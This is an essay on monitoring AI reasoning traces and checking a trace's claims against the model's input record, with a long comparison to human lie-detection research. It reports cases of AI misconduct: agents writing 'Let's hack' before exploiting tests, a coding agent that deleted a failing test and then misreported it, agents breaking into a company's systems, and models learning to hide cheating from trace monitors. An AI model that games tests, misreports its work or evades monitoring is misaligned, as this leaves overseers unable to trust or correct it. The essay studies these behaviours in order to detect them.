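# Checking AI reasoning traces against the inputs the model received

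## Reasoning traces, monitors and the argument for checking claims

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. It began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers at Google found that models did better on arithmetic and common-sense problems when the prompt led them to reason step by step. *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) retells a standard example. A juggler has 16 balls. Half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When asked directly for the number of blue golf balls, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered 8. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that there were 8 golf balls, that half of those were blue, and that the answer was 4.

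Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have routinely trained reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer or act and do some of their reasoning in it. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word). A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the trace as a form of working memory. They argue that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through it at some point.

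Developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final result and leave the trace ungraded, so training does less to make the trace look good. The trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat.

Many providers withhold the raw trace, meaning the tokens as the model generated them, and show users a summary instead. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summary may drop the original's hedges, false starts and self-corrections, and may add coherence or even claims that the original lacked. They did not measure how often this happens. Such changes would make it harder to check a trace against facts, because a false statement in the summary could have come from the summariser rather than the trace. Developers can avoid this problem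 by checking the raw traces of their own models, but outside auditors often have no access to them.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a trace and flags suspected misbehaviour. The developer's system can then block the response, substitute a safer action or pass the case to a person.

One reason for using software is the volume of text. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and many were millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 using AI models to read them.

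The other reason is that traces are informative. Korbak and colleagues note that models have often written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before exploiting a flaw in a test or sabotaging a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested several models on 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. There were weak spots, including very poor results in a test of whether reasoning about flattering the user was visible to a monitor.

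OpenAI varied what its monitors could see. Some read only the trace, some only the actions and answer, and some all the messages. A monitor that checks a trace against facts needs a wide view like the last one, because it needs the input record, which is the stored copy of everything the model received. For a chatbot, the record is fairly short. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any files the user attached, and any search results the product inserted. For an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, the record grows as the work goes on. It comes to include the contents of each file the agent opens, the output of each command, web pages, test results, emails, messages from other agents, and a log of the agent's own actions. The record doesn't include what a model learned in training, so it can't settle whether a sentence such as "Python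 lists start at zero" is true.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to update a set of software tests. The agent wrote in its trace that it had removed one failing test. In its report to the user, it then announced that the tests were converted, with a tick beside the heading, and did not mention the deletion there. Because the trace was accurate, someone who had it could see at once that the report was misleading. Zhang found severe overselling of this general sort in 1.8% of nearly 4,800 public coding sessions. Monitoring is harder when the trace itself is wrong.

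### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, sets a demanding standard under which the steps must be sound, matter to the conclusion, and disclose all the relevant causes. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Li and colleagues state the causal requirement in terms of the model's activations, the internal numerical values from which it computes its output. They define a step as faithful when the activations encode its content and that encoding contributes to the output.

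Monitorability is the degree to which a given monitor can detect a given behaviour from what it sees. OpenAI calls it two-sided because it depends on both the monitor and the model being monitored. Li and colleagues add a minimum standard that the monitor must beat a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common label, on cases its designers did not use to build it. Monitorability is much easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers can see what a model did and compare a monitor's verdict with it, but nobody can yet read the whole computation behind an answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses this advantage to propose scores that take little compute. They measure legibility, whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage, whether the trace contains the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer.

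A trace can be monitorable without being faithful. Barez and colleagues mention a model that calculated the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, when the correct figure was 13. A few lines later, it added "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and got the perimeter right. The trace never corrects the 16 or shows how the model got 13, so it is unfaithful at that step. But a monitor could still use the trace to tell how the model calculated the perimeter or to predict its answer.

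Faithfulness does not guarantee monitorability either, as a computer security experiment by Li and colleagues helps show. They had a model look for vulnerabilities in code, then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. In one case the model wrote that null characters in a piece of text would cause one function to underestimate the space that other functions needed. This plausible argument is wrong because all the functions involved stop reading at the same null character. The jury accepted it, but two human reviewers rejected it. Over 59 test cases, the jury's three-way verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, worse than the 53% a monitor would get by calling every analysis correct.

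Li and colleagues do not claim that the trace in the null-character case was faithful. Their causal evidence is modest. Removing an internal signal associated with spotting a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random signals changed between 5 and 11. But the jury would presumably have accepted the bad argument even if the trace was faithful, because a faithful record of that argument would contain the same words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may well make better jurors.

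*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts such failures by where they occur. The trace may lack the information a monitor needs, it may contain the information in a form that is hard for any reader to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. The security jury is an example of the third. Checking a trace against the input record could help with that kind of error when it concerns something in the record. It cannot supply reasoning that the model never wrote down. It also does not measure faithfulness, since a model can describe a document accurately in its trace and then reach its answer without using the document.

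### The 2025 position paper and current practice

The current research programme dates from July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues published their position paper. Roughly forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations wrote it, and its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. They gave two reasons to expect that traces could give monitors useful information. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write down its reasoning to finish. On easier tasks, it may still tend to do so out of habit. The first reason is stronger, since a habit can disappear.

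The paper acknowledges that even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning to complete a task, the trace may omit the incriminating part. The model might write only harmless-looking steps while the rest of the reasoning stays in its activations. The paper also says that some serious harms may not require much reasoning.

Its title calls the opportunity "fragile" because several developments could undermine it. If developers scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for results, traces could drift away from readable language. Grading traces directly could make them less honest, and training pressure on final answers could affect the traces too. New designs might let models reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train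 or release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The researchers made no recommendation on whether users should see raw traces, because showing them might push developers to train traces to look safe.

By late 2026 OpenAI routinely monitored its models, at least inside the company, and reasoning traces were one source of evidence among several. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), from March, describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviewed agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, lists several layers: probes that read activations, a model that reviews agents' work, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's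 *How we measure alignment* (2026), from early December, includes monitoring during both training and internal use.

The opportunity to monitor models through their reasoning traces may be shrinking. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), reported that models are likely to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent. The study tracked two proxies for monitorability, both of which it calls imperfect: how much a model can do without a trace, and how far it can control what its trace contains. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had already described safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post from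 5 December, described both OpenAI and Anthropic as discussing how to move beyond trace monitoring. Any method that works on the text of traces, including the one examined here, depends on models continuing to write informative ones.

### The argument for claim checks

A monitor that looks for signs of bad intent has little evidence to use when a reasoning trace looks innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The record of the model's inputs provides a second source of evidence. Police and other investigators have faced a similar difficulty with people. Demeanour cues (signs in how someone speaks or behaves) have performed poorly, so many researchers now favour checking what a person says against facts.

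The equivalent for a model starts from input claims, which are statements in a trace that the input record can confirm or refute. Korbak and colleagues quote a trace that reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The input record shows whether the website contained such an instruction. "Let's hack" may be useful to a monitor, but it states a plan and makes no claim about the inputs.

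A claim check compares one input claim with the record. For example, an agent might write in its trace that all the tests passed. That claim is supported if the log contains a full test run without failures, contradicted if the run ended in three failures, and unsupported if the agent never ran the tests. An unsupported claim of this kind is a fabrication, meaning an assertion with no basis in the inputs the model received, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

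The argument for adding claim checks to monitors concerns traces that would give a reader a false picture of the model's actions or reasons. All other traces count as honest here. The argument has four premises.

1. Traces that misrepresent what the model is doing contain input claims. This is false if such traces mislead mainly by omission, as when a model takes its answer from a hint in the prompt and never mentions the hint.
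2. A monitor can establish whether those claims are true. This is false if input records are too incomplete, or monitors too careless in reading them, for the verdicts to be reliable.
3. Misrepresenting traces fail claim checks more often than honest ones. This is false if ordinary misreadings and slips of memory produce as many failed checks in honest traces as misrepresentation does in the others.
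4. This stays so after the model has adapted to the checks. This is false if models come to keep their input claims accurate while misrepresenting matters that the record cannot settle, much as some models have learned in training to cheat without writing about it.

The strength of a failed check as evidence of misrepresentation depends on the size of the difference in premise 3. If misrepresenting traces fail ten times as often as honest ones, a failure multiplies the odds of misrepresentation by ten. If the two fail equally often, a failure is no evidence of misrepresentation, even when the monitor has read the record correctly. Premise 4 matters most for a developer who intends to use the checks for years or train on their results. Someone examining the logs of a model that has never been subjected to such checks does not need premise 4.

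## Demeanour and content in human lie detection

Demeanour cues, such as looking away, fidgeting and long pauses, are part of how a speaker behaves, not what the speaker says. Courts still give these cues weight. Bond and DePaulo (2006) note in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* that one set of American model jury instructions tells jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

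Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, each judge saw or heard 16 statements of just under a minute, without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people. The best group in any study averaged 73%.

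Judges could hear the words in most of these studies, so the 54% figure measures how well people detect lies from a stranger's manner and an unfamiliar story they cannot check, rather than from demeanour alone. Judges were better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see.

### How weak the cues are

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, sets out two explanations for these results. People may rely on the wrong cues, such as a lack of eye contact, which is popularly believed to indicate lying. Training could correct this. Or liars and truth tellers may behave so similarly that there is little to notice, even with training.

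A 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues points mainly to the second. They examined 158 possible cues and found that most had no reliable link with lying. Across 88 cues, the median effect was d = 0.10.

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) within each group. Suppose truth tellers pause for an average total of 10 seconds during a statement, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If liars have the same standard deviation and d is 0.10, they pause for an average of 10.5 seconds.

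We can convert d into accuracy if we assume that both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread and that half the speakers are lying. The best cut-off is then midway between the two averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. Let Φ(x) be the share of a normal curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. A share Φ(d/2) of truth tellers falls below the cut-off and, by symmetry, the same share of liars falls above it, so the accuracy is Φ(d/2).

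For d = 0.10, this is Φ(0.05), or about 52%. Someone who timed the pauses perfectly and called everyone above 10.25 seconds a liar would do only slightly better than chance. Reaching 75% accuracy would require a d of about 1.35, and 90% would require about 2.56.

The conversion works only when d is scaled by the spread among speakers or their statements. Bond and DePaulo scaled their d of roughly 0.40 for people's accuracy by differences between judges, so it can't be converted this way. Their d for the gap in apparent honesty between lies and truths was 0.24, which converts to just under 55%.

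### Combining cues

Weak cues might still be useful together. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples of liars and truth tellers for which researchers had tried to predict lying from two or more cues, using about eleven on average. The correlation between predicted and actual lying was 0.52.

That figure is too high. The researchers fitted each formula to statements they already knew to be true or false, so each formula partly reflects chance features of the sample. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would drop to 0.42 on new statements, which corresponds to d = 0.93 and an accuracy of 68%.

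This is the best evidence in favour of cues, and it also counters a common complaint about laboratory research. Lies by highly motivated people, most of them covering up a crime, were no easier to detect than other lies. Critics had argued that a frightened suspect would give himself away, whereas students telling trivial lies have no reason to. One explanation for the lack of difference is that innocent suspects are frightened too.

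The result is weaker evidence for the value of demeanour in particular, because nearly half of the cues concerned the content of speech, while a fifth were visible and about a tenth were vocal. The mix of cues made no significant difference to accuracy, so the analysis doesn't show that accuracy depended mostly on content either. A single cue often accounted for much of the accuracy, and the strongest cue in each sample had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying.

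There is also some doubt about the 68% figure. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, complains that cue research contains many overfitted models and relatively little testing on fresh data. Hartwig and Bond allowed for overfitting with a formula but did not try the prediction rules on new speakers. They also point out that the statistical approach needs many lies and truths told in similar situations by people whose honesty is already known, which a detective with one suspect does not have. Even if the rule were 68% accurate for both lies and truths, it would flag 68% of liars and 32% of truth tellers, so a verdict of "lying" would only about double the odds that the speaker was lying.

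### Judging what people say

People can do better than 54% if they attend to the right feature of a statement. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine experiments in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. In the first three, judges read handwritten accounts of 15 minutes spent on a university campus. Half of the writers described what they had really done there, while the rest had just acted out the theft of an exam and pretended to have been there as ordinary students.

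In the second and third experiments, some judges rated how truthful each account was, on a scale from −100 to +100, using whatever signs they liked. They gave honest accounts an average of 27 and false ones 25. Others rated only how detailed the accounts were, without being told that lying was involved. They gave honest accounts an average of 37 and false ones 15. When the researchers applied the best cut-off from one experiment to the other, the detail ratings classified 65–67% of accounts correctly, against 50–52% for the unguided ratings. A third group rated how verifiable the accounts were and did slightly better than the detail group.

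In another experiment, judges watched videos, and their ratings of detail clearly separated lies from truths, while their ratings of how much the speaker looked away barely did. In live interviews with 44 people, interviewers who treated a detail score of six or more out of ten as a sign of honesty were right 79% of the time, recognising 91% of truth tellers and 67% of liars.

In the last experiment, judges were less accurate when they considered other cues along with detail (59%) than when they used detail alone (66%). Hartwig and Bond found that combinations of cues did better than single cues, but a statistical formula can weight each cue using cases with known answers, while a person has to weigh them by feel. Verschuere and colleagues mention an American airport programme that cost $900 million and trained staff to screen passengers on 92 cues.

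These experiments have limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Participants were told to lie, and all the statements were about recent events that a truth teller could describe at length. Liars with more at stake might add details to sound credible. The judges also treated richness of detail as a sign of honesty without checking any of the details, so they could be misled by a rich account that was entirely false.

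The experiment in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to checking. It used interviews with 24 people who had committed a mock crime and 24 who had not. Each person answered the same questions twice, a week apart, without knowing there would be a second interview. Interviewers pressed them to answer quickly. The interviewers' judgements of who was lying were right 54% of the time.

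Masip and colleagues then gave transcripts to 475 students and 142 police officers. They told some readers to count answers that changed between interviews, evasive answers that contained no information, or both. Accuracy ranged from 60% to over 90% and was highest when readers counted both. Readers without instructions were about 75% accurate.

The readers had both interviews with each suspect and could compare the statements, whereas each interviewer met a given suspect only once. The readers' better results therefore don't show that seeing the suspects misled the interviewers. The questions were also designed to expose differences between the statements, and earlier analysis of the same interviews had shown that the two cues worked on them, so the rates would probably be lower elsewhere.

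### How people discover lies in ordinary life

Outside the laboratory, people can wait, ask around and look things up. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out. According to Sánchez and Masip's summary in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do* (2020), the students had typically learned the truth long after the lie, from other people, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they already knew. Only about 2% had relied on the liar's behaviour alone.

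A survey of this kind covers only the lies that people eventually discovered, and it depends on their memory of how they discovered them. It may also understate the role of behaviour. Someone who notices an odd hesitation and then checks a receipt will probably remember that the receipt revealed the lie, though the hesitation prompted them to check.

Sánchez and Masip's own results were less one-sided. They asked 70 students how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. All 26 who went on to describe one particular lie had mentioned behavioural cues in answer to the general question, and only 19% of them had mentioned outside information. When describing the actual lie, 81% mentioned behaviour, including verbal cues, and 73% mentioned outside information. Outside information seems to play a much larger part in actual lie detection than people believe, but these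 students still relied on behaviour, which may be enough to raise a suspicion but not to settle it.

### What corresponds to demeanour in a trace

Some features of a reasoning trace resemble human demeanour cues, such as facial expression and voice, because a monitor can register them without knowing whether anything in the trace is true. These features can include a cautious or breezy tone, expressions of confidence, fluency, self-correction and length.

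Richness of detail is harder to classify because it is part of the content. An honest person can draw details from memory, while a liar has to invent them and keep them consistent. But a language model can produce plausible detail about a file whether or not it has opened it, so detail may be a poor guide when checking a reasoning trace.

The figures from human research, including the 54%, describe people judging other people and do not carry over to a program reading traces, but some of the reasons behind the 54% may still apply. Just as innocent suspects get nervous, an honest model working on a hard problem may hedge and make false starts. A monitor that treated hesitation as suspicious would flag many such traces.

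Cues might work better on models than on people in one respect. Hartwig and Bond's formulas need many statements from similar situations, already labelled as lies or truths. A developer can produce such examples by running a model thousands of times on tasks where the correct account of events is known, and can then train a classifier on the style of the traces. This classifier could well do better than 68%. It would be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, or on the next version of the model, whose style may have changed in training. Developers would have few labelled examples from real use to correct it with, because they often don't know which traces were misleading.

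### Admissions

A serious objection to comparing today's monitors with people who read faces is that much of the success of trace monitoring comes from models that state outright what they are about to do, as in the "Let's hack" that Korbak and colleagues report. A plain statement of intent to cheat is content rather than demeanour, like an admission overheard on a tapped phone, so the failure of demeanour cues gives no reason to distrust it. Sánchez and Masip count a confession as outside information, alongside evidence and reports from third parties. Among the students who described a particular lie, 42% mentioned a confession.

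Another difference is that the liars in Bond and DePaulo's studies were trying to make someone believe them, while a model writing a trace may not be, especially when developers don't grade the trace. A private notebook would be a better human comparison than a police interview, but lie detection research contains little about notebooks.

Admissions can also reveal an agent's motive, which claim checks cannot. If an agent deletes a failing test, the log records the deletion but not whether the agent thought the test was obsolete or wanted to hide a fault. A sentence in the trace might show which, and a monitor can often spot such a sentence without searching a long input record. On this view, psychologists moved away from demeanour because they learned very little from it, and developers whose monitors already find explicit plans have no similar reason to stop looking for them.

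The objection holds for traces that contain admissions. Human lie detection gives no reason to replace monitors that look for statements of intent, and a developer who replaced them would lose good evidence. At most, the input record can help interpret an admission. "Hack" can mean a harmless quick fix, and a model may write a plan and abandon it, so it is worth comparing the words with the task and the log of actions.

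The human research is more relevant when a misleading trace contains no admission. A monitor that reads only such a trace is much like Bond and DePaulo's judges, since it has only what the account says, how it is said and how plausible it seems. Suppose an agent deletes a folder after writing, in an even tone, that the user asked it to clear out old files. The tone could easily be the same if the user had never asked. A monitor that also has the user's messages can check them for the request.

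## Checkable detail as a sign of truth

Checkable details can help an investigator even before anyone checks them. Someone who claims to have spent the afternoon in a café might mention the friend who came along and the card payment for the coffee, or might describe only the rain and the music. The Verifiability Approach, which Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) introduced in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, treats this choice of details as a clue to whether the claim is true.

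Nahari and her colleagues started from a dilemma that liars face. Liars want to give plenty of detail, because people tend to believe detailed accounts, but any detail that an investigator could look into might expose them. They can avoid this by filling the story with details that nobody can check. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smoker in a park who lights the last cigarette in the packet, is startled by a passing rabbit, drops the cigarette on the wet grass and swears. The scene is vivid, but no other person witnessed it, so nobody could check it. Nahari and her colleagues therefore expected truth tellers to offer more verifiable details, and liars more unverifiable ones.

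### What counts as a verifiable detail

*Using the verifiability of details as a test of deception* (Kleinberg, Nahari and Verschuere, 2016) defines a detail as verifiable if it describes an activity that the speaker carried out with an identifiable person, that an identifiable person witnessed, or that technology may have recorded. A text message sent to a friend at 12.30 am qualifies, but a chat with "a lady in the shop" about her flight and a drink offered by a stranger in a bar do not.

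A person can be identifiable without being named. Verschuere and colleagues counted a sandwich order as verifiable because the speaker gave it to "the person at the counter" of a campus cafeteria, and an investigator who knew the place and time could find out who was serving. Naming a person doesn't make a detail verifiable if that person witnessed nothing, as in "I sat at home reading about Marie Curie." "I had lunch with Anna" is verifiable because an investigator could ask Anna. It would still count as verifiable if Anna had been in another city that day, so the mention of her name doesn't show that she was at the lunch.

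Coders score a statement in two passes. They first mark each detail of perception, place or time, leaving out emotions and remarks that are not part of the events. They then decide whether each marked detail meets one of the three criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a couple who park outside their house and notice a neighbour's daughter kissing her boyfriend goodbye on the doorstep. This sentence has six details, all verifiable. Another sentence, about getting home and finding that a phone was gone, has two details, a time and a place, and neither is verifiable.

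The first sentence gets a high score partly because the speaker mentions a husband, who might back up a false story. Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations*, cite a survey in which 82% of people said they would lie for a romantic partner. They used a stricter rule for pairs of friends who gave each other an alibi. The truthful pairs had gone round a park together, answering questions such as how many slides the playground had. In the lying pairs, one friend did this alone while the other stole £20 from a purse in a locked office, and both then said they had been in the park together.

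The friend who really went to the park could describe it in true and checkable detail, but those details proved nothing about the thief. Vernham and colleagues therefore put them in a separate category. They also did not count the claim "we were together" unless the pair cited independent evidence, such as another person or a security camera. Truthful pairs gave more details that passed this test than lying pairs did.

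Hand-coding is slow, so Kleinberg and colleagues proposed automating it with software that recognises names of people, places and organisations, though only as a possible stand-in for the real criteria. The software would find two names in "I saw Dan in the Starbucks" and none in "I saw a guy in a cafe". But it would miss the cafeteria worker and count Marie Curie.

### The founding experiment and a replication

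In the founding experiment, 38 people spent half an hour on ordinary activities such as drinking coffee or visiting a bookshop. The researchers then asked some to write a truthful account of that half hour and others to write an entirely false one. The liars had not committed a real or staged crime. Two coders with two and a half hours of training scored the statements. They agreed on nearly 80% of the details and on whether a detail was verifiable in 88% of cases. A third coder settled their disagreements.

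The researchers used discriminant analysis, which finds the best dividing line between two groups. Using the number of verifiable details as the score, the analysis classified 30 of the 38 statements correctly (79%). Judging by the accuracy figures that Kleinberg and colleagues report, 17 of those 30 were true and 13 were false. The ratio of verifiable to unverifiable details classified 27 correctly (71%), and the total number of details classified 24 correctly (63%). Verifiability therefore seemed much more useful than detail in general, although the best score classified only six more statements correctly than the worst.

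*The verifiability approach*, by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, describes a second experiment that used a mock crime. Among participants who knew that the details would be checked, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 verifiable details and liars gave 7.0. The effect size was d = 1.14, which is very large for a single cue.

Verschuere and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment in Amsterdam with 72 people, after publicly registering their predictions and coding rules. As in the campus experiments described earlier, liars acted out the theft of an exam and then claimed to have spent the 15 minutes on ordinary student activities. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 verifiable details and liars gave 3.8 (d = 0.50). The effect was in the same direction as in the original experiment but less than half as large. The original experiment had allowed 30 minutes instead of 15, which may have given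 truth tellers more to report. Effects also commonly shrink by about half when other researchers repeat a study.

The total number of details, verifiable or not, separated the Amsterdam groups better, with a d of 0.80. Verschuere and colleagues found the same pattern when they obtained the data from the original mock-crime experiment, with 1.56 for all details against 1.14 for verifiable ones. So the second pass of coding, which distinguishes this method from older ones, lost useful information in both experiments. The founding experiment had the opposite result, and in more recent tests, judges who rated verifiability by feel did slightly better than judges who rated detail. It is still unclear whether verifiability adds anything to richness of detail.

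There is less support for the idea that liars pad their stories with uncheckable details. The Amsterdam liars gave fewer of these details than the truth tellers, 13.8 against 17.6, although the difference could have been due to chance. Liars seem to hold back checkable details without adding uncheckable ones to replace them.

### The pooled results

Two teams published meta-analyses in 2021. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), including Vrij and Nahari, reports that truth tellers gave more verifiable details than liars (g = 0.42 across 20 comparisons and 1,532 people). The statistic g is d with a small correction for sample size. Verifiable details also made up a larger share of truth tellers' statements (g = 0.49 across 18 comparisons and 1,359 people). This share is attractive in practice because it partly adjusts for differences in how much people talk.

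Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021), in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, pooled 28 comparisons and found d = 0.49 for the number of verifiable details (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). They found the same d for the share of details that were verifiable. Neither team found good evidence that liars give more unverifiable details. The two analyses presumably drew on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent datasets would give.

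Palena and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on whether the statement concerned an event and whether the researchers had explained the method to participants beforehand. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer found a substantially larger effect when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which makes sense because an innocent person usually has real companions and receipts to mention. They also found a smaller effect when participants had an incentive to appear credible. This is discouraging for police work, where nearly every suspect has such an incentive.

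The conversion used earlier for demeanour cues turns a d of 0.49 into Φ(0.245), or about 60% accuracy. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 55% and 64%. The conversion is rough because counts of verifiable details do not fit a normal curve well. In Amsterdam, the truth tellers' standard deviation was larger than their average, which happens when a few people give many details and most give few.

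Discussions of verbal lie detection often cite an accuracy of about 70%. *Cues to deception* gives "up to 70%" for two older methods: Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist of 19 features thought to be more common in truthful statements, and Reality Monitoring, a shorter list based on memory research. The Verifiability Approach would need a d of about 1.05 to reach 70%, more than twice the pooled estimate. The older figure may also be too high. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) cites an estimate that it overstates what people achieve with Criteria-Based Content Analysis by about 12 points, which would leave 58%. The reason given is that researchers had confused the best separation that statistics could produce with human performance.

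At 60% accuracy for both lies and truths, a verdict of "lying" multiplies the odds that someone is lying by only 1.5. Moving the cut-off doesn't make the method reliable. If the average scores of liars and truth tellers differ by 0.49 standard deviations (d = 0.49), a cut-off that caught 95% of liars would also flag about 88% of truth tellers.

### Outside the laboratory

Brennen and Magnussen concluded in 2022 that nobody had yet demonstrated the approach in the field and that it was too early for forensic use. They noted that most of the studies were too small and that the method's inventors had co-authored many of those with the largest effects. Verschuere and colleagues mention a review that found 13 published reports on the approach, each with at least one of the three inventors as an author. Verschuere's team believed their own replication might be the first fully independent test,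 though Verschuere had long collaborated with two of the inventors.

Real lies also tend to be less clear-cut than laboratory ones. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a liar can place one false element inside a mostly true account. For example, a person who really went shopping but invented the theft of a phone on the way home can supply witnesses for the shopping. In early tests on insurance claims, the approach did not help when most of the context around the lie could not be verified.

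More recent work has extended the method to new subjects without settling these doubts. In *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026) asked 410 people in Italy to write to a doctor for a sick-leave certificate. Half said they had had COVID-19 and described their illness, while the other half said they had not and made one up. Among participants who had not heard about the method, the honest group gave 4.7 verifiable details on average and the fakers 2.4.

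That is a d of about 1.1, well above the pooled estimate. But the total number of details in the same two groups (19.0 against 9.1) gives a d of about 1.2, so a plain count again did at least as well. The share of verifiable details barely differed, at 27% for the honest group and 28% for the fakers. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers sorted people by their reported medical history and could not randomly assign them to be honest or to fake. Ribatti and colleagues still list tests in medico-legal and occupational settings as future work.

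Their coding rules were broader than the original three criteria. For example, they counted searching for symptoms online and taking pills that a blood test could detect. Some adjustment is reasonable for a new subject, but it gives researchers more freedom to decide what counts. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2026), a review of a different verbal cue, notes more generally that such flexibility can lead to false positives.

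### Checkable and checked

In most of these studies, nobody checked whether the details were true. Ribatti and colleagues state that they studied whether people produced potentially verifiable content, not whether it was accurate. Under the coding rules, a coder judges from the statement alone whether an investigator could check a detail. If a faker invents a doctor's appointment at ten o'clock on Tuesday, it counts as verifiable and pushes the score towards honesty, even though a telephone call to the surgery would show that it was false.

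To the extent that the method works, it works because liars are less willing or less able to offer checkable details. A truth teller who met a friend can say so, while a liar must either leave the meeting out or invent one, and inventing one is risky if someone might check. If nobody could check, a liar could name as many friends as a truth teller.

Some evidence suggests that reluctance alone can produce this kind of difference. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which truth tellers and liars went on the same mission. The liars were told to lie only about why they had gone, and the interviewer never asked about that. They could therefore truthfully describe everything they had done, yet they gave fewer details than the truth tellers. In another experiment, liars had to leave out one part of a mission and could be honest about the rest,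 but they gave less detail about the honest parts too. They were also more likely to say that they had tried to keep their stories simple. Both experiments counted all details, not just verifiable ones, so they are clearer evidence of reluctance to talk than of fear of being checked.

*All mouth and trousers?*, a study of people lying about their opinions, reports that the amount of detail is a better sign of truth when people describe past activities than when they express opinions. One possible reason is that investigators can check activities more easily, so liars are warier of describing them. Another is that opinions are easier to make up.

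Laboratory participants may not fear a check much. All 72 Amsterdam participants had heard that the interviewer would check their details, but only 33 thought this likely. Verschuere and colleagues suspect that students realise an experimenter can't obtain security footage or search their phones. Among those who expected a check, d was 0.64 instead of 0.50, which fits the theory, but the group was so small that the confidence interval included zero. If fear of a check matters, the approach might work better in a police station than in these studies. This is a reasonable argument for field trials, though the weaker results among people with an incentive to seem credible count against it.

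Counting checkable details and checking them are therefore different methods with different weaknesses. Counting depends on how the speaker expects the listener to behave, while checking depends on whether the investigator has a good record to compare with the statement. Checking can expose even a liar who isn't afraid of being caught. The 60% figure applies to counting, so it is weak evidence of how well checking works.

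### Traces with no interviewer in view

Software could count the checkable details in a reasoning trace, such as file names, line numbers, quotations and test results, and treat a vague trace as suspicious. But a model may not be writing its trace to convince anyone, so it may lack whatever keeps a human liar from naming a false witness.

A model can also easily invent details. It can write that line 40 of a configuration file sets the time limit to 30 seconds without having opened the file. The number of checkable details also depends on the task. Kleinberg and colleagues restrict the Verifiability Approach to events because opinions contain nothing to verify. Similarly, a trace about repairing a program will contain many checkable details, while one about the tone of a poem will contain few, even if it is truthful.

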